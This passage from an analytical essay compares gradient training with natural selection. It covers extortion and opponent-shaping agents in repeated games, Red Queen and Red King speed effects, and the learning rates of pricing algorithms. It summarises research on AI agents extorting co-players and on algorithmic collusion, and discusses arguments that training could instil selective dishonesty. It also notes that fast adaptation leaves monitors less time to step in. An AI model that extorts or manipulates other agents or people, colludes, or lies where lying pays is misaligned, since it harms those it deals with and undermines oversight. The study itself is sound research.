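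People's resistance to extortion has limits, too. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students. They varied the length of the game and whether the students knew their partner was a computer. When students did not know, generous programs still earned more than extortionate ones, even over 500 rounds. When students did know, the two earned about the same in 60-round games.

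But when the students knew they were playing a program and had 500 rounds to learn, the extortioner averaged 2.94 a round and the generous program 2.26. The students cooperated with the extortioner about as often as with the generous program, and in the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine, and that they need time to discover that giving in raises their own score. An AI agent trained only to raise its own reward does not start out demanding fairness, and it usually has far more than 500 rounds to learn.

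## Gradient steps compared with natural selection

In most of these shaping experiments, the co-players changed because gradient steps updated their weights, whereas a population of frogs or splitfins changes because some individuals leave more offspring than others. One equation from evolutionary theory covers both kinds of change and helps show where they differ.

### One equation for both

George Price published the equation in the early 1970s. Let θ be a trait and *w* an individual's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average. From one generation to the next, the mean of the trait changes by

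Δθ<sub>mean</sub> = Cov(*w*, θ) + E(*w* Δθ).

The covariance, Cov(*w*, θ), is the effect of selection. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The average, E(*w* Δθ), is the effect of inheritance. Δθ is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's, and the average gives more weight to parents with more offspring.

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) rewrites the covariance as *f* × Var(θ), where *f* is the slope of fitness with respect to the trait and Var(θ) is the trait's variance. Suppose half the females in a splitfin population have a response threshold of 0.3 on some scale, and the other half 0.7. The mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.04. Females with higher thresholds waste less time on males' tail bands, so suppose fitness rises with the threshold at a slope of 0.5,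 which gives the two types relative fitnesses of 0.9 and 1.1. If daughters inherit their mothers' thresholds, the types make up 45% and 55% of the next generation. The mean rises to 0.52, an increase of 0.02, which equals *f* × Var(θ) = 0.5 × 0.04.

Now suppose that the females differ only because of what they ate when young, and that every daughter grows up with a threshold of 0.5. The covariance is still 0.02. But the daughters of low-threshold mothers are 0.2 above their mothers and the daughters of high-threshold mothers are 0.2 below, so the inheritance part is 0.45 × 0.2 − 0.55 × 0.2 = −0.02. The two parts cancel, and the population's mean threshold does not change. Selection cannot shift a trait that has no heritable variance, however steep the slope.

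A gradient learner holds a single value of θ, so it has no variance, but it can still move. It moves by η*f*, where *f* is the slope and η is a step size chosen by its designer, which takes the place of the variance in natural selection. With η = 0.04 and a slope of 0.5, it moves by 0.02, the same as a population with a variance of 0.04 on that slope.

Frank extends the comparison to many traits or weights at once, with the formula

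Δθ = M*f* + *b* + ξ.

| Part | In natural selection | In gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Force, *f* | Slope of fitness with respect to each trait | Slope of reward with respect to each weight |
| Metric, M | Variances and covariances of the traits | Step size, the same for every weight in the simplest method |
| Bias, *b* | Changes during inheritance, such as mutation that tends in one direction | Momentum from earlier steps, or a pull towards default values |
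| Noise, ξ | Chance in which individuals survive and breed | Chance in which examples or games a step uses |

The metric matters for manipulation because it lets selection on one trait slow the evolution of another. Suppose that females who ignore tail bands also tend to ignore real larvae, and that their thresholds for responding to each have a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of 0.03. Fitness rises with the band threshold at a slope of 0.5, but changes with the larva threshold at a slope of −0.4 because females who ignore larvae miss food. The band threshold then rises by 0.04 × 0.5 − 0.03 × 0.4 = 0.008 per generation, two fifths of the 0.02 it would rise without the covariance. Plain gradient descent has no covariances in its metric, so each weight moves according to its own slope. But the same weights can still affect several behaviours, so a network may be just as slow to learn to distinguish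 the lure from the food.

This common form proves less than it might seem to, because Frank offers it as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis. Bayesian updating and Newton's method of optimisation also fit the formula. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) gives a more specific result for a single neural network whose parameters mutate at random, with each mutation accepted or rejected by chance. On average, the network follows the gradient without anyone calculating it.

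To see why, suppose a mutation is equally likely to raise or lower θ by 0.1, and its chance of being accepted is one half plus the change in fitness. If the slope is 0.5, upward mutations are accepted 55% of the time and downward ones 45%, so the average move is 0.05 × 0.55 − 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.005. If the slope doubles to 1, the acceptance rates become 60% and 40%, and the average move doubles to 0.01. In the paper's method, the match with gradient steps is exact only as the size of mutations approaches zero, though it also appeared in simulations with larger mutations.

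Natural selection and gradient descent match with respect to a given measure of performance. In an arms race that measure keeps changing, because the fitness of a response threshold depends on what the signallers are doing. The two processes may therefore move in the same direction at the next step but follow different paths over a thousand steps, if they differ in how they produce variation or in what they keep.

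### Variation, populations and memory

Selection uses up the variance it depends on. In the splitfin example, once 95% of females have the threshold of 0.7, the variance has fallen to 0.0076, and a slope of 0.5 moves the mean by only 0.0038. When the last low-threshold female dies, the mean stops at 0.7, even if 0.9 would be better. Only mutation or another source of new variants can move it again. This dependence can allow manipulation, as in Noble's signalling model, where signallers could exploit receivers whose thresholds mutated at a tenth of the usual rate.

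A gradient learner doesn't run out of variance in this way, but it can still lack the variation it needs to learn. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the formula for expected reward gives the slope even for an agent that never cooperates. An agent that has to estimate the slope from its own games can't do so if it never cooperates, because it has no data on what cooperating would bring. It needs variation in its actions, much as natural selection needs inherited variation. A designer can supply this by making the agent explore.

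Natural selection also differs from gradient steps in that it changes a population rather than an individual. A female splitfin's genes don't change when a male fools her. She leaves fewer offspring, so the next generation contains fewer females like her. A population can also contain several types at once, so a lure that works on some females may fail on others. A gradient learner is a single set of weights, and when it loses a game, those same weights are updated. A shaper can therefore push the learner in a chosen direction and then play against the updated version. A male splitfin can't do this, because the females he meets will be dead before the population has responded.

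Biologists have long known that what animals learn during their lives affects evolution even when offspring inherit none of it. Frank illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. Each individual inherits a string of 20 binary digits, and only one of the roughly one million possible strings brings high fitness. Selection can't move the population gradually towards that string, because every wrong string does equally badly. Hinton and Nowlan then let individuals try out random changes to their strings during life, though offspring still inherit the original string. An individual born two digits from the target is more likely to hit on it than one born ten digits away, so fitness now rises gradually towards the target and selection can move the population closer to it.

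By the same reasoning, if birds born almost able to recognise a cuckoo's egg can learn the rest, natural selection could gradually lead to birds that recognise it without learning.

AI agents learn both through weight updates and in context. Weight updates carry over, since each gradient step starts from the weights the previous one produced. In-context learning disappears when the episode ends, as an animal's learning largely does when it dies, and training preserves only a tendency to learn in a particular way. An agent that extorts an in-context learner therefore has to start again in the next game, unless its co-player is also training on those games and the pressure gradually changes the co-player's weights. Such weight changes took the agents of Weis and colleagues from mutual extortion to cooperation.

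### Does selection ever shape?

Natural selection and a naive gradient learner both follow the current slope without looking ahead. A designer can give a gradient learner the shaping term, which credits an agent for how its behaviour changes a co-player's next learning step, but ordinary selection has nothing that would provide such a term.

The small game used earlier to explain LOLA shows why. Agent 1's reward was 2*y* − *x*²/2 and agent 2's was *xy* − *y*²/2. Now let *x* be a trait in one species and *y* a trait in another, and add each reward to some baseline fitness. Everyone in species 1 has *x* = 0 until a mutant appears with *x* = 0.2, which lowers its fitness by 0.02. The mutant may nudge the evolution of species 2 towards a higher *y*. But all of species 1 interacts with species 2, so a rise in *y* helps the mutant's descendants and their competitors equally. That shared gain adds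 nothing to the covariance between fitness and *x*, while the mutant's own loss makes the covariance negative, so selection removes the mutant. Both species remain at zero, just as two naive learners would, although each would gain 2 if *x* and *y* were both 2.

The argument applies to restraint as well as to generosity. A male splitfin with an unusually effective band gains matings now. If females evolve resistance as a result, it harms every male, including those with modest bands. Selection therefore doesn't favor males that go easy on females to keep them responsive. A shaping agent, however, can benefit from holding back to keep its co-player responsive. The language-model shaper of Garcia Segura and colleagues did this for a time before it exploited its co-player almost completely. AI manipulators may therefore not push their targets into resistance as animal manipulators do, because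 they may have a reason for restraint that the animals lack.

There are two kinds of exception, and both depend on who receives the benefits. In the first, an animal lives long enough to receive them itself. Suppose an individual of species 1 spends its whole life with one partner that learns. The partner's *y* is 0 for the first half of its life and equals *x* for the second half. The individual's average payoff is then *x* − *x*²/2, which is highest at *x* = 1. If the partner learned at once, the best value would be 2, the same as for an agent with full foresight. Selection can therefore favour animals that teach or punish, even if they don't understand what they are doing, because the partner's response affects their own lifetime fitness. Ordinary training taught agents to extort in-context learners for the same reason. The co-player learned within the game, so the reward included the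 effects of its learning and no shaping term was necessary.

The other exception involves relatives. Suppose both species live in local groups, offspring stay where they were born, and each group of species 2 has adapted to its neighbours, so that *y* equals the local average of *x*. A group with a high *x* then benefits from the high *y* it has caused. Frank gives a version of the Price equation for such cases, which adds the effect of selection between groups to the average effect within them. Let the mean of *x* be 0.5 and its total variance 0.04, with 0.01 between groups and 0.03 within them. Within a group, a higher *x* only lowers the payoff, with a slope of −0.5. Between groups, payoffs follow 2*x* − *x*²/2, and the slope is 1.5. The two effects, 0.03 × (−0.5) = −0.015 and 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015, cancel, so the mean of *x* stays at 0.5. It would fall to 0 if groups did not differ, and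 rise to 2 if all the variance lay between groups.

A lineage can benefit from steering another lineage's evolution this way, but only under demanding conditions. Groups have to stay distinct for as long as the other species takes to adapt locally, and migration in either species erodes the advantage.

The claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Selection can favour shaping a partner that learns if the shaper lives long enough to benefit. It can favour shaping another lineage's evolution only where the benefits go mainly to the shaper's kin. A LOLA agent routinely meets the co-player it has changed again, and it shares the benefits with nobody. Much of its advantage over a mutant fish comes from these conditions rather than from the sophistication of its calculation.

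### The dispute about evolution and AI training

Writers on AI risk have argued for years about whether evolution is a good model of training. Most of that argument concerns a single system and its developers rather than agents that learn from one another, so only parts of it matter here.

*The Standard Analogy*, an invented dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, presents the usual case for the comparison. The pessimist argues that human evolution is the only known example of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence inside it. Evolution selected for fitness, yet the concept of fitness plays no part in human motivation. On this view, AI training could likewise produce minds that pursue something other than what their developers rewarded. A related worry is the "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that would make existing safety methods fail, much as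 human abilities advanced faster than genetic evolution.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human jump had a cause which AI training lacks. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, and nearly all of that learning is lost when the person dies, while the genes change only slightly. Culture lets humans pass some of it on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survives, culture accumulates information around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers train one large model and keep what it learns, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and then adjusting the starting point. Pope notes that one well-known method with an inner and an outer loop used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop,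 and that later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner-loop computation.

Pope concludes that if we understand why something happened in evolution, and the cause is absent in AI development, then evolution should play no part in forecasting how quickly AI develops. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people had turned out to care mainly about their genetic fitness, everyone would have found this reassuring, so the opposite observation must be some reason for concern. He also thought Pope required too much in asking for an inner learner with billions of times more optimisation behind it than the outer process, since an inner learner only has to be better at the things that matter. Other critics questioned Pope's biology,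 pointing out that many animals pass on some of what they learn, for instance when the young imitate their parents.

Pope's observation about what survives is the part of the argument that is useful for agents that shape each other. It explains why changes to a co-player's weights last, while changes to its in-context learning do not. The size of the human jump is irrelevant here. The two-level shaping experiments are also far from Pope's ratio of a billion to one, since M-FOS made one adjustment for every 100 updates by its co-player. In the logical dispute, Mowshowitz seems right that a missing cause removes only the conclusions that depended on it. Fish lack cultural inheritance, but this is no reason to doubt that a reliable response makes an AI agent exploitable, because that conclusion doesn't depend on how the response was passed on.

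*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* describes gradient descent and natural selection as "optimizers that blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior", but emphasises that they differ in capacity. It is an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known defenders of the comparison. All the information natural selection accumulated about building humans had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, and it could gain only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent calculates, for each batch of text, how changing each of billions or trillions of parameters would affect the model's predictions.

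Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that putting AI agents through the same social pressures that humans faced would not produce the same scruples. In their account, early humans benefited from looking honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. A few genes cannot encode complete rules for when to lie, so the simplest way to make a person look honest was sometimes to make that person care about honesty. Gradient descent has room for a vast number of separate patterns, so it can instill honesty in the situations where honesty is useful and dishonesty in the rest.

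This argument bears on agents that influence one another, but it is a conjecture that no experiment supports. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that gradient descent also has some bias towards simple solutions, and whether the argument holds depends on how strong that bias is. The argument also applies to honesty as a disposition, not to the reliability of signals. A toad's croak would still reveal its size if toads had a thousand times as much DNA. The greater capacity does suggest that a trained agent could learn a different way of handling each kind of co-player, whereas selection on a small genome would have to produce either a rule of thumb or an animal that learns.

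*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* includes arms races in its list of things the comparison gets right. It says that attackers can usually beat defenders when the attack consists of inputs designed to make a model fail, and that evolutionary arms races are very common. By Bartha's test for analogies, this is still only a resemblance, because races can be common in both settings without having the same winner. For example, the splitfins resist where many image classifiers do not.

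### Breeding, and selection among programs

Several critics of the comparison prefer selective breeding as a model. Breeders decide which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, just as developers decide what to reward and what data to use. Their favourite example is dogs, which people bred, mostly successfully, to get along with humans.

Defenders of the original analogy answer that a selector controls only what it can detect. Tigers look bright orange to humans, but their prey cannot tell orange from green, so nothing selected against the colour. Breeders who selected pugs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems. Breeders also start with an animal whose nature they largely know, while developers of a new kind of AI system do not. The critics reply that developers have finer tools, since they can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, and that nobody could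 breed a dog to speak English.

Breeding is closer to AI training than natural selection is, in that people choose the target. But traits move in nearly the same way under breeding as in the wild. If a breeder sets the slope at 0.5 and the stock has a variance of 0.04, the trait shifts by 0.02, as it would in the wild. If the stock doesn't vary, the trait doesn't shift. The breeder still has to wait for the right variants to be born, so in this respect gradient descent differs from breeding as much as it differs from natural selection.

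Breeding, however, removes the obstacle to foresight. A breeder can keep each line of animals with its own partners, wait for the partners to adapt, and then choose which line to continue. In the small game, such a breeder would choose *x* = 2. Lu and colleagues did much the same when they used a genetic algorithm to find the M-FOS agent that exploited LOLA. The algorithm used selection without a shaping term, but each candidate's score covered a long series of its co-player's updates, so the score included what the candidate gained by shaping them.

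That search is one of many cases in which AI developers select among variants, so training and evolution differ only in degree. Frank places learning methods along a spectrum, from those that use only the slope at a single point to those that compare a whole population. CMA-ES, a popular method near the population end, tests variants around its current best guess and moves towards those that score well. Unlike a natural population, it is designed to maintain its variance, so that strong selection does not stop its progress. Other methods train many agents by gradient steps and occasionally replace a weak agent with a copy of a strong one, including everything the strong one has learned. Some developers have language models write the variants, which are therefore far less random than mutations.

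Selection among trained agents can bring back the problem that the mutant fish faced. Suppose two agents share one co-player, whose *y* settles at the average of their two values of *x*. A shaper, which foresees this and maximises its own reward, will choose *x* = 1. If the other agent is naive and stays at 0, *y* settles at 0.5, and the shaper earns 0.5 while the naive agent earns 1. Two shapers would have earned 1.5 each. But a developer who compares the two scores and copies the winner will copy the naive agent, and the next pair, both naive, will earn nothing.

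## Who adapts faster, and whom that favours

Which side gains depends on how fast each adapts compared with the co-player it faces. A gradient learner can take thousands of steps in the time a splitfin needs to grow up, but this difference is little help in predicting who gains, because fish adapt to other fish and AI agents mostly adapt to other agents.

Suppose a parasite needs one month to overcome a new defence in its host, and the host then needs ten months to evolve another. The parasite succeeds in ten months out of every eleven. If both evolved a hundred times faster, it would still succeed for the same fraction of the time. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, proved the equivalent for two gradient learners that adjust continuously. Multiplying both learning rates by the same number changes only how quickly the learners move along their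 path.

Absolute speed still matters to anyone outside the race. If two agents both speed up a hundredfold, their speeds relative to each other stay the same, but the people monitoring them have less time to step in because those people haven't sped up too.

### The Red Queen and the Red King

Biologists call the faster side's advantage the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run just to stay where she is. Leigh Van Valen borrowed the name in 1973 for a somewhat different idea. As *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) summarises it, species must keep evolving to survive because their enemies evolve too, yet on average their fitness doesn't improve. Biologists came to expect the faster side to win when they applied this idea to pairs of enemies.

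Theory suggests that the side that adapts faster does better when one side's gain is the other's loss. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) models two populations, one of which benefits when their types match and the other when they differ, much as a parasite benefits from matching its host's weak point. The faster population did better in the long run, whether its speed came from shorter generations, more mutation, larger numbers or stronger selection. Selection can be stronger on the side with more to lose. Dawkins and Krebs pointed out that a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while the fox only misses a meal.

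Adapting faster can be a disadvantage when both sides gain from dealing with each other. Ants protect certain caterpillars, which feed them in return, and each would do better if it gave less and received more. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, found that in such partnerships the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefits.

A small game shows why. Members of population A meet members of population B, and each individual is either selfish or generous. When a selfish individual meets a generous one, the selfish one gets 3 points and the generous one gets 1. Two generous individuals get 2 points each, and two selfish ones get nothing. If a fraction *s* of the other population is selfish, a selfish individual averages 3(1 − *s*) points and a generous one averages 2 − *s*. A selfish individual therefore does better than a generous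 one when less than half of the other population is selfish, and worse when more than half is.

If 60% of A and 70% of B start out selfish, both populations are above the tipping point, so generosity has the higher payoff in both. Under the Price equation, each population's rate of change is the payoff difference times the variance. In A, selfishness lowers the payoff by 0.4 and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the selfish fraction falls at a rate of 0.096. In B, the figures are 0.2 and 0.21, so the rate is 0.042. If the two populations otherwise evolve equally fast, the selfish fraction of A falls below 50% first. Selfishness then has the higher payoff in B, which becomes entirely selfish and gets the payoff of 3.

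If B adapts ten times faster, its rate becomes 0.42, and it crosses the tipping point while A is still about 58% selfish. From then on, selfishness does better in A and generosity does better in B, so A gets the payoff of 3, even though B began as the more selfish population. The outcome switches when B adapts about 4.3 times as fast as A.

| Selfish at the start | Who takes the 3 at equal speeds | Who takes the 3 if B is ten times faster |
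|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, 70% of B | B | A |
| 40% of A, 30% of B | A | B |
| 60% of A, 40% of B | A | A |

In the second row, both populations start below the tipping point, so each is becoming more selfish. The fast population reaches a selfish majority first, and the slow one then has to adjust to it. In the third row, both populations are already moving towards the outcome where A is selfish and B is generous, so speed makes no difference.

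A species therefore gains from adapting quickly when there is a benefit to take, but from adapting slowly when one side has to concede. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in a book chapter of the same year, compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied, which lets a species commit to a threat. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) adds a reason to expect mostly selfish starting points. Each species multiplies most where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so migrants tend to be selfish, and the partners they meet are selfish too.

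### What decides which speed pays

With a tipping point of 50%, neither the fast nor the slow population has an overall advantage if all starting points are equally likely. The Red King effect appears when the tipping point is lower. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's original game, the tipping point was one third selfish members. If the speed gap is very large, the fast population adapts to the slow one's starting mix, so the slow population wins whenever more than a third of its members start out selfish, which is true of two thirds of its possible starting points.

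Larger groups move the tipping point the other way. Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, let several individuals interact at once, as when many ants tend one caterpillar. Everyone gains 2 if at least one individual is generous, and the generous individuals split a loss of 1. With two players, this is Bergstrom and Lachmann's game. With 20, someone else will usually provide the benefit, so an individual is better off being generous only when at least about 94% of the others are selfish. In both versions, one species evolved eight times faster than the other. Most starting points favoured the slower species when there were two players, but the faster one when there were 20.

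Rewards for cooperating can restore the slow side's advantage. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, added a reward whose size depends on how many individuals cooperate. This makes generosity worthwhile even when fewer of the others are selfish. Above a certain reward, the advantage moved from the fast species to the slow one. A slow host dealing with many fast partners also tended to have the advantage, but the fast side did better when many individuals on each side interacted. When both species adapted at the same speed, the one with fewer participants still got relatively more.

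The reason a population is slow also matters. Veller and colleagues followed their partnerships for long enough that rare mutations occasionally knocked a population out of a settled arrangement. Differences in generation time and mutation rate then stopped mattering. A population that mutates more often is more likely to be the one that breaks up the old arrangement and also the one that moves into a new one, and these two effects cancel. Differences in the strength of selection still mattered, but their effect was the opposite of what it was in the short run. AI agents can also be slow for several reasons, such as small steps, rare updates or noisy data, and these may not have the same consequences.

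The Red King effect has been shown mostly in models. In *Should we hail the Red King?*, Ametrano, Lumbsch and colleagues (2022) wrote that empirical evidence was still lacking. They compared about 2,000 genes between lichen fungi, which live in partnership with algae or bacteria, and related fungi that don't. The lichen fungi had evolved more slowly, but they thought the likely cause was longer generations. We also can't tell from their measurements which partner benefits more from a lichen.

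### The slower side as leader

The slow population in the worked game gains just by staying put while the other adjusts. A slow side can gain more if it accounts for the other side's response when it changes, which is easy when the other side adapts much faster.

In the game used to explain LOLA, agent 1's reward was 2*y* − *x*²/2 and agent 2's was *xy* − *y*²/2. Suppose agent 2 adapts so quickly that *y* equals *x* before agent 1 makes its next change. If agent 1 tries out values of *x* and keeps whichever earns most, it will settle on *x* = 2, as an agent with full foresight would, and both agents will get a reward of 2. Agent 1 needs no shaping term, because the result of each trial already includes the effect of agent 2's reply.

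If agent 1 is instead the faster one, it answers every *y* with *x* = 0, which is always its best reply. Agent 2 then earns −*y*²/2, so it settles on *y* = 0 and both agents get 0. With the same reward functions, both agents do better when agent 1 is the slower one.

Learning more slowly than the other agent gives agent 1 the opportunity to shape it, but whether agent 1 does so depends on how it measures its success. If it calculates its slope while treating *y* as fixed, it will still move towards *x* = 0, however slowly it learns.

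Game theorists call a player that commits first the leader and a player that replies the follower. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) showed that how often each side updates can determine which one leads. For example, if a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers write emails to get past it, so the filter leads. If its owner retrains it every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, spammers have to anticipate how the filter will react, so they lead. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, with a large enough gap in speed and suitable learning rules, play converges to the outcome in which the slower side leads. The filter's owner can therefore choose whether to lead or follow by choosing how often to retrain.

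Others can control an agent because it reacts quickly. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would register a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on. The drivers could do this without access to the algorithm because they knew it would respond. But for one common type of classifier, Zrnic and colleagues proved that both the classifier's owner and the people it assesses do better when the people lead and the owner follows.

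*Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2013) found that natural selection can produce an exploitative leader in the same way. Extortion doesn't last within one large population, because successful extortioners increasingly meet one another and earn nothing. Extortioners in one of two separate populations avoid this problem. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 40 hosts, each with its own 20 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host). A cooperator lost 1 point and gave its partner 3, so each side earned 2 when both cooperated and 0 when both defected. Everyone cooperated at the start.

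When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they gained at first by defecting. The hosts then evolved to extort them, which made cooperation the symbionts' best reply. The hosts finished with payoffs of more than 2 each, and their average gain was over ten times that of the symbionts.

The hosts could shape their symbionts because a host lived long enough to benefit from the cooperation it brought about. Their slower adaptation also kept them from exploiting that cooperation. An extortionate host whose symbionts cooperate fully can earn more for a while by defecting every time, but this removes the symbionts' reason to cooperate. Symbionts that adapt within the host's lifetime soon stop cooperating, which leaves the defecting host worse off. If hosts and symbionts adapt at the same speed, the symbionts respond too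 late for selection to penalise such hosts.

All of this assumes that the faster side follows its own reward. A computer program with a fixed strategy never adapts, so it is the slowest possible player. Yet in a 2014 experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, extortionate programs earned less than generous ones because many of the students playing against them refused to give in.

### Fast in context, slow in weights

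A company may release an AI model and leave its weights unchanged for months, while the agents that deal with it adapt within a single episode. In the population game, such a model corresponds to a slow population that has stopped evolving. Freezing makes the model a leader, but whether that favours it depends on how it behaved when its developers froze it. If it was 60% selfish, its co-players do best by being generous, and the model averages 2.6 while they average 1.4. If it was 40% selfish, they do best by being selfish, and the model averages 0.6 while they average 1.8.

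Many models also learn in context, so an agent whose weights change slowly can still adapt quickly within an episode. Weis and colleagues used such an agent, with frozen weights, as an extortion victim. Freezing the weights gave it no advantage, because it still adapted within the episode. It would have been in a very different position with a fixed policy of returning cooperation and punishing defection.

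Saying that one agent adapts "faster" than another is therefore ambiguous unless we specify which behaviour is changing and over what period. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) applies this distinction to pricing agents, some of which use language models. Each agent combines a policy from earlier training with a rule for adapting during the game, and the paper examines which combinations a rational seller would choose.

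Animals also adapt at two speeds. A bird learns to recognise cuckoo eggs during its life, while its species evolves over thousands of years. A manipulator can exploit how the bird learns without changing the bird's genes, just as an extortioner can exploit in-context learning without changing any weights. Conclusions about animals that learn quickly, but whose way of learning changes slowly, can therefore carry over to AI agents.

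A bird's generation time and capacity to learn are themselves products of evolution, and a bird species can't stop evolving for a year to hold out against cuckoos. Engineers, however, can change how fast an AI agent adapts. Gokhale and Traulsen note that their model, like Bergstrom and Lachmann's, assumes that behaviour evolves much faster than the rate of evolution does. That assumption is reasonable for ants and caterpillars, but not for AI agents, whose engineers can multiply a learning rate by ten overnight. They can also stop weight updates while leaving in-context learning intact, or clear an agent's memory after each episode while its weights keep changing.

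Experimenters can control which side of a microbial arms race evolves. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes an experiment on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In one treatment, researchers kept supplying a phage with its original bacteria from frozen stocks, so only the phage could adapt. The phage's genes changed significantly faster in a second treatment, where the bacteria could evolve too and the phage had more to keep up with. People can also set how fast AI agents adapt, so in this respect the agents resemble laboratory animals more than wild ones. But the person who sets the speeds for AI agents may also profit from the result.

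### When firms choose the learning rate

Pricing algorithms offer the most direct recent evidence on how learning speed affects agents. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues studied two firms that each let an algorithm choose between a high and a low price. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with the high price as cooperation. Each algorithm follows its own gradient, and neither can respond to the other's past moves or calculate a shaping term. Prices always end up low. The firms choose only how fast their algorithms learn, and each picks the rate that earns it the most profit during learning, with earlier profits counting for more.

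A firm can end up worse off if its algorithm reaches the low price quickly, even though charging less always earns more in any single round. In one of their examples, two high-price firms earn 8 each and two low-price firms lose 1 each. If only one firm charges the low price, it earns 9 and the other loses 3. Cutting the price therefore gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if its rival's price is low. A firm whose algorithm cuts quickly gives its rival's algorithm a steeper payoff gradient towards the low price, so the high prices that benefit both firms disappear sooner.

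Both algorithms in the example start with a 90% chance of charging the high price. If one firm sets its learning rate at 1, the other does best with about 0.91. If both firms choose freely, each settles on about 0.48, and neither gains by changing its rate alone. The firms have slowed their algorithms to steer each other's learning, even though the algorithms are naive learners. More patient firms choose even lower rates.

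The conclusion reverses if undercutting a high-price rival gains more than matching a low-price one. The standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition, since defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. An agent that quickly learns to defect reduces the other's gain from defecting, so the other learns to defect more slowly and cooperates for longer. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that under this condition a faster learning rate is always better, whatever rate the other agent uses. As in the biologists' models, whether it is better to adapt faster or slower depends on the payoffs.

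Faster learners did better in simulations by Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), reported in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which pairs of algorithms set prices in several model markets. Among algorithms using tabular Q-learning, an older method that keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation, those with higher learning rates consistently made more profit. Newer algorithms based on neural networks also quickly outperformed Q-learners that had already been trained. The first result is better evidence about speed, because the second compares methods that may differ in many other ways. Neither result contradicts the slow equilibrium, which requires particular payoffs and starting prices, and firms that choose their learning rates with their rivals in mind.

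No one has yet shown that companies set learning rates this way in real markets. If they do, the advantage from a favourable ratio may not last, since a rival can adjust its own rate just as easily. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report from ongoing work that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side always has a reason to speed up. If two firms both double their rates, the ratio stays the same, but everyone else has half as much time to notice what the firms' algorithms are doing.

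## What changes when agents can be copied

A developer can change an agent's learning rate overnight, and can make a thousand copies of the agent just as quickly. The copies have identical weights, so they tend to respond alike to the same situation, whereas even sister splitfins differ. Copying changes which opponents an agent meets, how a manipulator can prepare for them, and how many agents a single weakness affects. Copies might also seem to have no reason to manipulate each other.

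### Extortioners that meet themselves

The extortioner described earlier, which takes three times its co-player's surplus, averages 41/11, or about 3.73, against a player that always cooperates but only 1 against its own copy. If a fraction *f* of its games are against copies and everyone else cooperates, its average is

*f* × 1 + (1 − *f*) × 41/11.

Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points. The extortioner does better than that only if fewer than 4 in 15 of its games are against copies (41 − 30*f* > 33, where *f* is the share of its games against copies).

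The limit falls quickly if other players give in less. One extortioner earned 3.13 against students near the end of 500-round games. If it earned that from everyone other than its copies, it would reach the limit when it met copies in about 6% of its games.

Passing the limit does not stop extortion from spreading. Suppose a large population contains only extortioners and unconditional cooperators, who meet at random. A cooperator scores 3 with another cooperator and 21/11 with an extortioner. Extortioners have the higher average until they make up 4/9 of the population, because they lower the cooperators' scores as well as their own. A developer who keeps copying whichever type scores higher will reach that mixture, in which both types average about 2.52.

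All of this assumes fixed strategies that treat copies and strangers alike. Two extortioners that keep learning can lead each other to cooperate, as the agents of Weis and colleagues did. An agent that recognised its copies could cooperate with them and extort everyone else. An agent that only sellers use never bargains against a copy of itself, much like the extortionate hosts in the earlier simulation.

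*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) analyzes how extortion fares within a single population. Every strategy in the model enforces a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, described by a baseline and a slope. The baseline is what the strategy earns against itself. The slope is the change in the co-player's payoff for each point of change in the strategy's own. The extortioner above has a baseline of 1 and a slope of 1/3. Generous strategies, at the other extreme, have a baseline of 3 and bear the larger share of any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff.

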